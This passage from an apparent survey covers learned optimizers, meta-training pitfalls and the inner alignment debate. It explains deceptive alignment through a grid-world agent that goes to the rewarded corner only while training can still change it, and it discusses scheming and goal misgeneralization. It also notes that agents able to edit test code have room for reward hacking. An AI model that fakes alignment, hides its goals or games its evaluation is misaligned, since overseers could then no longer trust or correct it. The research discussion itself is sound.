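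Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tries to allow for this. The system runs the current and edited harness on the same tasks, calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the gain, and subtracts a term proportional to how much the edit shifted the distribution of rewards. It accepts the edit if the result is above a small negative tolerance. To apply this correction, the designer must somehow know a limit on how strongly edits affect the tasks the agent meets. Sengupta does not prove that the error budget still holds when the system proposes its own edits and those edits change the distribution on which it is judged. Wu and colleagues' theorem allows a system to propose its own edits, but only if each test remains valid, and they say that establishing this validity needs a new argument when the distribution changes.

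Sengupta's experiments do not settle the question. In single runs on 52 real software problems, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta left the acceptance test for harness edits out of those runs because it took too long.

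## Whether a learned algorithm keeps the objective it was trained on

Statistical tests can stop a system from adopting edits that lower its score. They don't help if the score doesn't measure what the designers wanted, or if the learned algorithm optimizes for something other than the score. The first problem occurs even when the system learns only a step size, which cannot have a goal of its own.

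### Short-horizon bias

Meta-training repeats the whole inner loop thousands of times, so designers usually score runs far shorter than the ones users need. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this favours step sizes that are too small. They used the noisy quadratic model, with a different curvature $h$ in each direction. If $A_t$ is the average squared distance from the minimum in one direction, a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

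$$A_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)^2 A_t + (\eta h\sigma)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The loss that the optimizer can still remove is half the sum of $hA_t$ over all directions.

Suppose one direction is steep ($h=1$), the other is shallow ($h=0.01$), and $\sigma=1$ in both. If $A$ starts at 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the shallow one, each contributes 0.5 to the loss. Two step sizes then compare as follows:

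| Steps taken | Step size | Loss, steep direction | Loss, shallow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.490 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.452 | 0.619 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.335 | 0.361 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.234 |

An outer loop that scores runs of 10 steps will choose the smaller step size, 0.1, because it quickly reduces the noise in the steep direction. Over 200 steps, the larger step size, 0.5, reaches a lower loss because it makes much more progress in the shallow direction. Taking 200 steps of size 0.5 and then 20 of size 0.1 is better still, and brings the loss down to 0.093, compared with 0.348 for 220 steps of size 0.1. But the benefit of the large steps appears only late in the run, so a short run can't reveal it.

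Wu and colleagues tested this on a problem with 1,000 directions and runs of 250 steps. A schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best constant settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimized for the end of the run. The bias arises only with both noise and uneven curvature, which neural network training usually has. Without noise, the one-step schedule matched the one optimized for the end of the run. They also proved that looking one step ahead is optimal for plain gradient descent when every direction has the same curvature and noise.

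They found the same bias when training a small handwritten-digit classifier. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned on 100-step runs led to a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned on 20,000-step runs, although the difference in classification error was smaller.

These experiments tuned only step sizes and momentum. A learned optimizer can have the same problem without a step-size setting, because its update rule can shrink the steps over time. Adagrad, a hand-designed optimizer similar to Adam, does this by summing squared gradients instead of averaging them.

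A better outer loop would not help, and could make things worse. In early trials, Wu and colleagues noticed that when an outer loop optimized its score badly, it sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well. They suggest reducing the noise or evening out the curvature. But when they removed the noise only from the trial runs that the outer loop scored, the loop chose step sizes so large that training became unstable.

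### The argument for a separate inner objective

Longer runs would fix short-horizon bias, since the learned schedule does exactly what the outer loop selects for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a harder case, in which training produces a network that runs its own optimization algorithm with its own objective.

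"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything, even though a person optimized its design to keep water in a bottle. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and the score it improves the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. The base optimizer runs the outer loop, and the mesa-optimizer runs the inner loop.

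Mesa-optimization occurs when designers train a network for a task other than optimization, such as playing a game, and the network learns to search because search helps with that task. A learned optimizer such as Celo2 is not a mesa-optimizer in this sense, because its designers built it to optimize and supply the loss.

Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be more likely when tasks are varied. In their simple model, training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search on each task uses up $f(x)$ of these. Training spreads the rest over $N$ tasks, each of which needs a completely different strategy. The total for each task is

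$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Let $P=1000$ and $f(x)=10x$, so $x$ can be at most 100. With 5 tasks, a network that does no search gets 200 bits per task, while one that does as much search as possible gets 100. With 100 tasks, the network without search gets 10 bits per task, while the searching network still gets 100. The advantage of search is smaller than the model predicts if the tasks have much in common, since a rule learned for one task would then help with others.

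They also argue that search is a compact way to store a complicated strategy. A list of every turn in a long maze takes up more space than a general method for finding paths, so training that favours simple networks may favour search. Learned search should be more likely in large networks and networks with memory. Penalising computing time or adding hand-written search to the system should make it less likely.

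The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective because training selects for behaviour:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

The network's weights are $\theta$, and its behaviour is $\pi_\theta$. As in the earlier example of the green door, the outer loop evaluates only behaviour. For example, a cleaning robot might try to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean well in training, but in a house with potted plants it might vacuum up the soil.

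Good behaviour can also depend on a mistake. Suppose a robot's objective is to minimize the amount of matter in existence, and it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean until it gets a more accurate model of the world.

Hubinger and colleagues expect substitute objectives to be common in complex environments because they are often simpler and easier to pursue than the training objective. They draw an analogy to evolution, which made children averse to pain. Without that aversion, a child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

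The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training in order to keep a different objective. In one example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training will replace its objective, so it will reach B only once. It can keep its objective by going to A on the first two runs, then go to B on the remaining three. During the first two runs, nobody could distinguish it from an agent with the intended objective.

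This requires the learned algorithm to have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, to have some model of what training selects for, and to expect training to end. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical arguments rather than examples. They wrote in 2019 that machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

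### Objections and replies

One objection is that search uses too much computation. *Inner search processes are not compute efficient* points out that a short program can be very slow, such as one that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Gradient descent adjusts a network that has a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 steps in sequence, rather than looking for the shortest program. Any computation the network spends comparing candidates can't go toward better rules of thumb.

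The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, and notes that a network could pursue a target without search, as a thermostat does. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that general-purpose heuristics and the recursive structure of search are further reasons to expect inner search. The limit on sequential steps applies only to one pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes, so it can propose and compare candidates in the text.

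Networks may also fall somewhere between search and fixed rules. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower, explicit search. If networks work like this, researchers may not find a separate objective inside them. One participant in the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* warns that this would make it very difficult to check a network's objective by inspecting its internals, even if its behaviour generalized badly.

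Another objection is to the common argument that training will probably produce a wrong objective because many objectives would lead to good performance in training and only a few of them are the intended one. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes a version of this argument about AI systems that scheme, which means hiding their real goals to gain power. It argues that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize.

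One example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost all functions that solve those 992 problems fail on the others, yet trained networks do generalize. Researchers have also deliberately built networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but classify less than 53 per cent of test examples correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their weights were close to those of a normally trained network that classified 98.5 per cent correctly. Training therefore strongly favours solutions that generalize, even though many solutions that fit the training data do not.

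This is a convincing reply to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that the learned objective will be the intended one. The test problems in these examples resemble the training problems. When two objectives agree on all the training data, which one is learned depends on the other biases of the training process, and these may favour the wrong one.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also questions whether an inner objective would control a system's behaviour. Its example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. According to the essay, as the number of plans grows, the system would likely choose odd plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never performing surgery, rather than plans to blackmail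 the hospital's managers. This is a reason to doubt scheming, but the system would still fail to provide the operation.

Greater ability does not necessarily correct a wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions, and a reward model, which predicts the reward. If the reward model is biased, a more accurate world model can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

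### Gradient descent inside transformers

Experiments have since shown that training can produce an optimization algorithm that nobody wrote. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next value in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each value $s_t$ is the previous one multiplied by a matrix that differs between sequences, so the network has to estimate the matrix from the values so far. One method is to use gradient descent to find the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

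$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

They proved that one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of a transformer's main component, can carry out a step of this method. Consider the sequence 8, 4, 2, where the true multiplier is 0.5 and the next value should be 1. Starting from $\Phi=0$ with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent gives

$$\Phi = 0.01\,(4\times8+2\times4)=0.4$$

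The prediction is therefore $0.4\times2=0.8$. The attention layer multiplies the current value, 2, by each earlier value and uses the products to weight the values that came next:

$$0.01\,\big[(2\times8)\times4+(2\times4)\times2\big]=0.8$$

This is the same calculation in a different order.

After training, single-layer networks matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained standard transformers with three and seven attention layers. The transformers' errors closely matched those of three and seven steps of a more advanced algorithm that also corrects for uneven curvature. The first layer paired each value with the one before it, which gave the later layers a small training set.

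These networks had learned to optimize, and their objective matched the one they were trained on. The inner algorithm reduced squared prediction error, as the outer loop had trained the network to do. The single-layer network fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition only loosely, because it never explicitly represents $\Phi$ or compares candidates.

When von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks a new task, in which the sequence alternated between inputs and their labels, the inner objective that had suited the training task was slightly wrong. The networks still paired every value with the next one. For $n$ examples, this added $n-1$ false pairs, each joining a label to the unrelated input that followed it. The predictions improved with more examples but remained worse than those of ordinary linear regression.

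Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied when training leads a one-layer linear transformer to learn gradient descent. In their sequences, a hidden matrix produces each value from the previous one by multiplying every coordinate by a number of magnitude 1. If the coordinates of the first value are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, a network trained from suitable initial weights learns to perform exactly one step of gradient descent. If every sequence instead starts with a value whose coordinates are all ones, the network generally does not learn plain gradient descent.

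Even when the network learns gradient descent, its predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose a coordinate's first value $x$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. After training on long sequences, the network's prediction for that coordinate, given a long sequence, is about

$$\frac{x^2}{5\sigma^2}\times\text{the correct value}$$

Since $x^2$ averages $\sigma^2$, the prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value. The network has learned a single step size, which is right only when $x$ is about 2.24 standard deviations from zero. If every sequence starts with one non-zero coordinate of the same magnitude, the step size is always right and the network recovers the sequence. Zheng and colleagues give a precise condition for this and note that most of the commonly used distributions do not meet it. An inner algorithm can therefore have the right objective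 and still fail to achieve it.

It is less clear whether large language models learn from examples in this way. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that earlier studies trained networks specifically for in-context learning and used hand-constructed weights unlike those of real language models. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided the first problem by training only on next-value prediction, but their sequences were artificial. Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the outputs of LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, in different ways.

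They regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) also calls the question debated, and *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists competing explanations. One alternative is that the model uses the examples to infer which task it faces.

### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers can test whether an agent pursues the wrong goal without knowing whether it contains an optimizer. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on video games in which two goals led to the same behaviour, then changed the games so that the goals led to different behaviour. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

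In CoinRun, an agent has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The coin had some influence, because the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

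They found similar results in mazes. An agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

In a third game, an agent collected keys and received a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

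Parts of the same system can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves and learned from the critic's estimates. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, which matched neither the intended goal of getting the coin nor the critic's goal of reaching the wall.

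To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour, one in which it pursues some reward and one in which it follows fixed reactions. In a small grid, the first explanation was about eight million times better at fitting an agent that went to the goal's old location, while the second was a better fit for an agent that got lost. The calculation is impractical in large environments. They stress that their results do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that a network can misgeneralize a goal without any internal search.

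A more recent study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), examines whether a different training objective would help. Standard training maximizes the average reward over randomly generated levels. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end gets a reward of 1 in 999 levels and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.999. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could accept that agent.

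The alternative is to minimize the largest regret across levels, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. The same agent has a regret of 1 on the unusual level, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best result would not produce it. The study proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret.

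In grid-world experiments, training on randomly generated levels led to goal misgeneralization, while existing methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust. These methods did not always find a policy that minimized the largest regret, so the theorem does not cover every agent they produced. They also need levels that distinguish the goals. If the coin is at the end of every level the training process can generate, an agent that ignores the coin has no regret. Meta-training on the average score across tasks has the same weakness as standard training.

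### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

The outer loop can also change a learner's behaviour, even when the learner's score stays the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose actions affect the data they receive later. A news recommender, for instance, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like or by making them more predictable. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learning algorithm does not pick up a behaviour that would raise the score.

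Their reinforcement learning test is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. The designers wanted an agent that considers only the immediate reward, so it should always defect. Always defecting here represents a system that doesn't manipulate its future circumstances, though it would be a poor strategy in ordinary life.

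Agents trained with an ordinary learning algorithm passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates gets a reward of 0 per move and one that always defects gets −0.5, so the outer loop copied the cooperators even though each agent's learning rule gave no weight to future rewards.

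The same effect appeared in a prediction test, where a learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. Predicting zero for both minimized the expected squared error at the current step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed all the variation in the other at the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error and lowered the total error over time if the other number's variance was large enough. Ordinary training did not exploit this, but population-based training often did.

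This is roughly the reverse of short-horizon bias, in which the outer loop rewarded results over too short a period. Here the outer loop rewarded benefits that arrived later than the designers wanted to count. The agent in the game had only one adjustable number, its probability of defecting, so it could not have a separate inner objective. The outer loop instead changed what the system as a whole was selected for.

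A longer time horizon is not the only cause of cooperation. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, and so gets a higher reward. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action, can make the same mistake without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it continued to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

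Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training, except that cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some runs with small populations and frequent selection.

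Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people whose interests matched the recommendations used the service more. Adding population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. At accuracies above 60 per cent, it caused more of both changes than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

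## Experiments with learned optimizers and discovered learning rules

### Early learned optimizers

Meta-training takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually do it on small problems and then test whether the optimizer works on larger or different ones. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to output weight updates for a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier had 20 hidden units, and each run lasted 100 steps. The optimizer applied the same rule to every weight but kept a separate memory for each, so it could also train networks of other sizes.

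The learned optimizer outperformed Adam and three other standard optimizers with tuned step sizes, and was still ahead after 200 steps. It also worked on a classifier with 40 hidden units and on one with two hidden layers. But it failed on a classifier that used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, instead of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Few users would consider this a new kind of problem, since the data, the task and the number of weights stayed the same.

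A learned optimizer can also fail on runs much longer than those it was meta-trained on. In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) meta-trained optimizers of a conventional design on runs of 1,000 steps, then used them on runs of 25,000. The best of these diverged after 8,000 steps on a simple image classifier. On a language model it reduced the loss but became unstable, and on an image transformer it made no progress.

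*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes an optimizer meta-trained to lower the training loss. It did so faster than existing methods, but the models it trained performed poorly on test data. A second optimizer, meta-trained on validation loss instead, outperformed existing methods on test data.

### What reverse engineering found

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues examined how recurrent learned optimizers compute their updates. They trained the optimizers on four small problems: linear regression, a two-variable test function with a curved valley, a toy classification task and handwritten digits. Each optimizer received only the gradient as input.

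The researchers mainly studied the optimizer by freezing its memory at some point in a run and graphing the update it would make for every possible gradient. For gradient descent, this graph is a straight line, and the step size sets its slope. Momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, shifts the line up or down. Adam's rescaling changes the slope, and gradient clipping, which caps the effect of very large gradients, flattens both ends.

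The learned optimizers' graphs showed all of these effects. Near the point where its memory settles, each network behaved almost like a linear system, with several quantities $v_j$ that follow

$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g + \text{constant}$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $k$ counts steps. This is ordinary momentum running at several speeds at once. In some of the optimizers, the main $\beta_j$ exactly matched the best value found by tuning a hand-designed momentum optimizer, and the two performed equally well.

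On two of the four problems, the optimizer had also learned a step-size schedule. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed it gradients of zero, its memory still moved along a fixed path, and the step size changed along the way. The optimizer in effect tracks elapsed time, with a schedule fitted to the length of the runs it was trained on, so a much longer run would get a schedule suited to a short one.

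These findings partly explain how learned optimizers work, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they lack a complete picture of how the mechanisms fit together. A further finding, that the digit optimizer used different step sizes for different layers, is only a correlation. The largest model any of these optimizers trained had 82,250 weights.

### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve the generalization problem by scaling up meta-training. They used about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (TPUs are Google's AI chips) to meta-train the optimizer on image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and many other kinds of network. They also altered the tasks at random, for example by changing the numerical precision.

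VeLO has two levels of networks. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network with 512 units reads summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of the run completed, and sets the parameters of a tiny network with four units per layer. This tiny network computes the update for each weight. The user does not choose a step size, but *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that the user must specify the total number of steps in advance.

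On 83 small test tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size every time, and more than four times faster on about half of them. On over 85 per cent of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam. Its failures came on tasks unlike those in meta-training:

| Change from meta-training | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger models | VeLO fell behind tuned Adam on a 650-million-parameter image model and was unstable on an 8-billion-parameter language model |
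| Runs of 200,000 steps or more | On a model of crystal energies, results became worse than those of shorter VeLO runs |
| Continuing a finished run | The loss often spiked or slowly diverged, depending on how the user restarted the optimizer |
| Reinforcement learning | With one training method, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still |

Metz and colleagues found that many training runs on a language model with 100 million parameters diverged because the signals inside the model grew until they exceeded the computer's numerical precision. A small amount of weight decay fixed this but added a setting that users might have to tune. They also released a version with "guard rails", which automatically shortens runs of more than 150,000 steps by combining several batches of data into each step.

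VeLO's training runs can also look strange. Because meta-training scored only the final loss, the loss may level off or even rise partway through a run, then drop sharply just before the end. The step sizes for different weight matrices can differ by a factor of a million. When Moudgil and colleagues trained an image model with VeLO, the overall size of the weights changed in an unusual way, which they also attribute to scoring only the final loss. A rising loss is usually a sign of trouble with Adam but may be part of a successful run with VeLO, which makes real instability harder to notice in time.

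### Optimizers that train other optimizers

Learned optimizers are usually trained by a hand-designed optimizer, but a learned optimizer could do this instead. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) used a learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch, and compared this to a compiler that compiles its own source code.

*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, 2021) used no hand-designed optimizer. A population of randomly initialized optimizers trained themselves. Progress was slow at first and then rapid, because each improvement also made them better at training themselves. People still designed the process that guided them, a form of population-based training.

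Metz and colleagues later used about 4,000 machines to have VeLO, whose meta-training tasks had included other learned optimizers, train a fresh copy of its own architecture. Training quickly diverged. VeLO could train an older, simpler architecture, which kept improving. In a smaller experiment, quadrupling the number of tasks in each batch made training much more stable, which suggests that noisy gradients were part of the problem, but well-tuned Adam still produced a better result. They concluded in 2022 that self-improving optimizers were out of reach.

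### Celo2 and the return of hand-designed parts

Celo2, published in February 2026, needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. In chip-hours, that is about 650,000 times less than VeLO, although the chips differ. Moudgil and colleagues achieved this by learning much less of the optimizer. At each step, Celo2 does the following:

1. It updates running averages of the gradient over three different timescales, an average of the squared gradient, and some summary statistics for each matrix.
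2. It turns these into features for each weight and rescales them to a standard size.
3. A small network, with two layers of eight units, converts the features into a proposed change $\Delta p$.
4. A fixed procedure orthogonalizes the matrix of proposed changes.
5. Another fixed operation divides the matrix by its root-mean-square size.
6. It applies the result with the user's step size $\eta$ and weight decay.

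Only the network in step 3 is learned. Celo2 uses Adam instead of the network for biases and other parameters that form a single row of numbers. The user supplies a schedule that raises $\eta$ at the start of the run and then lowers it. An earlier version, Celo, learned its own schedule and failed to generalize to large tasks.

The division in step 5 uses

$$\|\Delta p\|_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta p_i^2}$$

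where $n$ is the number of entries. Leaving out orthogonalization for a moment, suppose the network proposes changes of 3 and 4. Their root-mean-square is about 3.54, so the rescaled changes are 0.85 and 1.13. If the same network met an unfamiliar task and proposed 3,000 and 4,000, the rescaled changes would be identical. The network therefore cannot make the update too large, whatever it outputs.

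Orthogonalization makes the matrix change by about the same amount in each direction. If the network outputs a change of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, orthogonalization makes both about 1, so the larger change no longer dominates. The procedure comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer, and makes Celo2's training runs take about 1.3 times as long as Adam's.

Neither operation checks whether the update points downhill. If the network output $-3$ and $-4$ when it should have output 3 and 4, Celo2 would take a full-sized step in the wrong direction. The rescaled update also doesn't shrink as the gradient does, so the run settles only because the schedule reduces $\eta$. Celo2 has been stable in experiments, but the convergence proofs for learned optimizers do not cover it.

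Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than its meta-training tasks, and outperformed tuned AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and VeLO. It also trained an image model for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in meta-training, and matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On Atari games, it performed about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. The comparison with VeLO somewhat favours Celo2, because Moudgil and colleagues usually reported Celo2's best result from seven step sizes, while VeLO set its step size automatically. On one Atari game, the largest step size made Celo2 unstable.

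They also tested which parts of the recipe mattered, using a 30-million-parameter language model and a version of Celo2 without orthogonalization or Adam. The validation loss was 3.812 with the full recipe and 3.961 without the rescaling in step 5. Adding that rescaling only after meta-training gave 3.992, so the network has to be meta-trained with it. The loss was highest, at 4.417, without the random rescaling of model weights that made the meta-training tasks more varied.

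Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output instead of ordinary momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, this version had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. The default Celo2 finished slightly worse than Muon, at 3.3679. The learned network seems to have sped up the middle of training but made almost no difference to the final loss.

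### Wider networks and longer runs

µLO also adds a hand-designed correction to a learned optimizer, but for the specific problem of wider networks. Each hidden unit adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. If an optimizer moves all the incoming weights by the same amount, and these changes reinforce each other, the effect on the unit grows with the number of inputs. An update that works well at a width of 128 would have 64 times the effect at a width of 8,192.

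Thérien and colleagues therefore divide each hidden layer's updates by the layer's number of inputs, and adjust the initial weights and the output layer to match. Assuming that weights and inputs become aligned during training, they prove that this gives the correct scaling for two learned optimizer architectures, including VeLO's.

To test the scaling correction, the researchers meta-trained optimizers with and without it, using the same architectures, tasks and amount of computation. The networks used for meta-training were at most 1,024 units wide. On the widest test networks, the uncorrected optimizers either diverged within 1,000 steps or failed to reduce the loss, while the corrected ones trained smoothly for 5,000 steps. Since the optimizers otherwise matched, the correction probably caused the difference.

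The corrected optimizers also remained stable on networks with 16 layers instead of 3, and on the 25,000-step runs where the uncorrected ones had failed. The theory doesn't predict either result. Thérien and colleagues suspect that the correction helps by keeping the signals inside the network steady.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) changes meta-training to improve long runs. Small errors in each update accumulate, which makes later steps more likely to fail. But meta-training usually starts every run from random weights, so it spends much of its time on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. The method saves the state with the lowest loss from each run and starts some later runs from there.

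When they did this too often, meta-training became unstable, because an untrained optimizer produces very noisy results in these difficult states. They solved this with help from a hand-designed "expert" optimizer. At each step, the model's weights are a mixture of what the two optimizers would produce:

$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{n+1}^{\text{expert}} + \alpha\,\theta_{n+1}^{\text{learned}}$$

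During meta-training, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The learned optimizer is first rewarded for imitating the expert and later only for reducing the loss, so it can eventually outperform the expert. Muon was the best expert for Celo2.

Meta-training took less than 7 GPU-hours. The improved Celo2 beat AdamW on every test task and beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. On image classification, the learned optimizers tended to overfit unless Huang and colleagues altered the training images much more heavily than was best for AdamW. A user who switched optimizers but kept the old settings could therefore get a worse model, even if training seemed to go well.

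### Searching for a rule as a program

Some researchers search for a learning rule written as a short program. AutoML-Zero (2020) went furthest, because it searched for an entire learning algorithm, including the model, and built it from basic mathematical operations. Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023, came from a narrower search for optimizers. Its update is

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\operatorname{sign}(c_t)+\lambda\theta_t\right)$$

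$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ is a running average and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay. The sign function discards the size of $c_t$, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly $\eta$ whether its gradient is 0.001 or 100. Anyone can see from the formula that Lion will keep jumping back and forth around a minimum unless the user reduces $\eta$. It would be much harder to work this out from the weights of a neural network.

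*Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) found that the updates of learned optimizers resembled Lion's and clearly differed from those of gradient descent and Adam. The flattened graphs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found show that their learned optimizers also limit the effect of large gradients, though less strongly than Lion does.

Language models can now run the search for new optimizers. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) started from a deliberately naive template and had two agents improve it over 100 rounds. One agent edited the optimizer's code, and the other edited the instructions that both agents followed. The optimizers are for black-box problems, in which the optimizer can only try inputs and observe the results, so they do not train neural networks. Yu and colleagues report that the evolved optimizers outperformed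 the best human-designed ones on three types of problem.

The setup gives the agents some opportunity for reward hacking, because the project they edit includes the test procedure's code as well as the optimizer. The search also used scores on the test problems to choose which versions to develop further, so high scores on those problems are weaker evidence than success on new ones would be.

### DiscoRL

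Learned Policy Gradient (2020) was an early example of a discovered rule for reinforcement learning. Its designers found it on simple tasks such as grid worlds, then used it to train agents on Atari games.

DiscoRL (2025) did this on a much larger scale. Its outer loop trains a meta-network, which Gaspard (2026) describes in *GREMLIN* as a "teacher". The teacher reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent then adjusts its network toward these targets.

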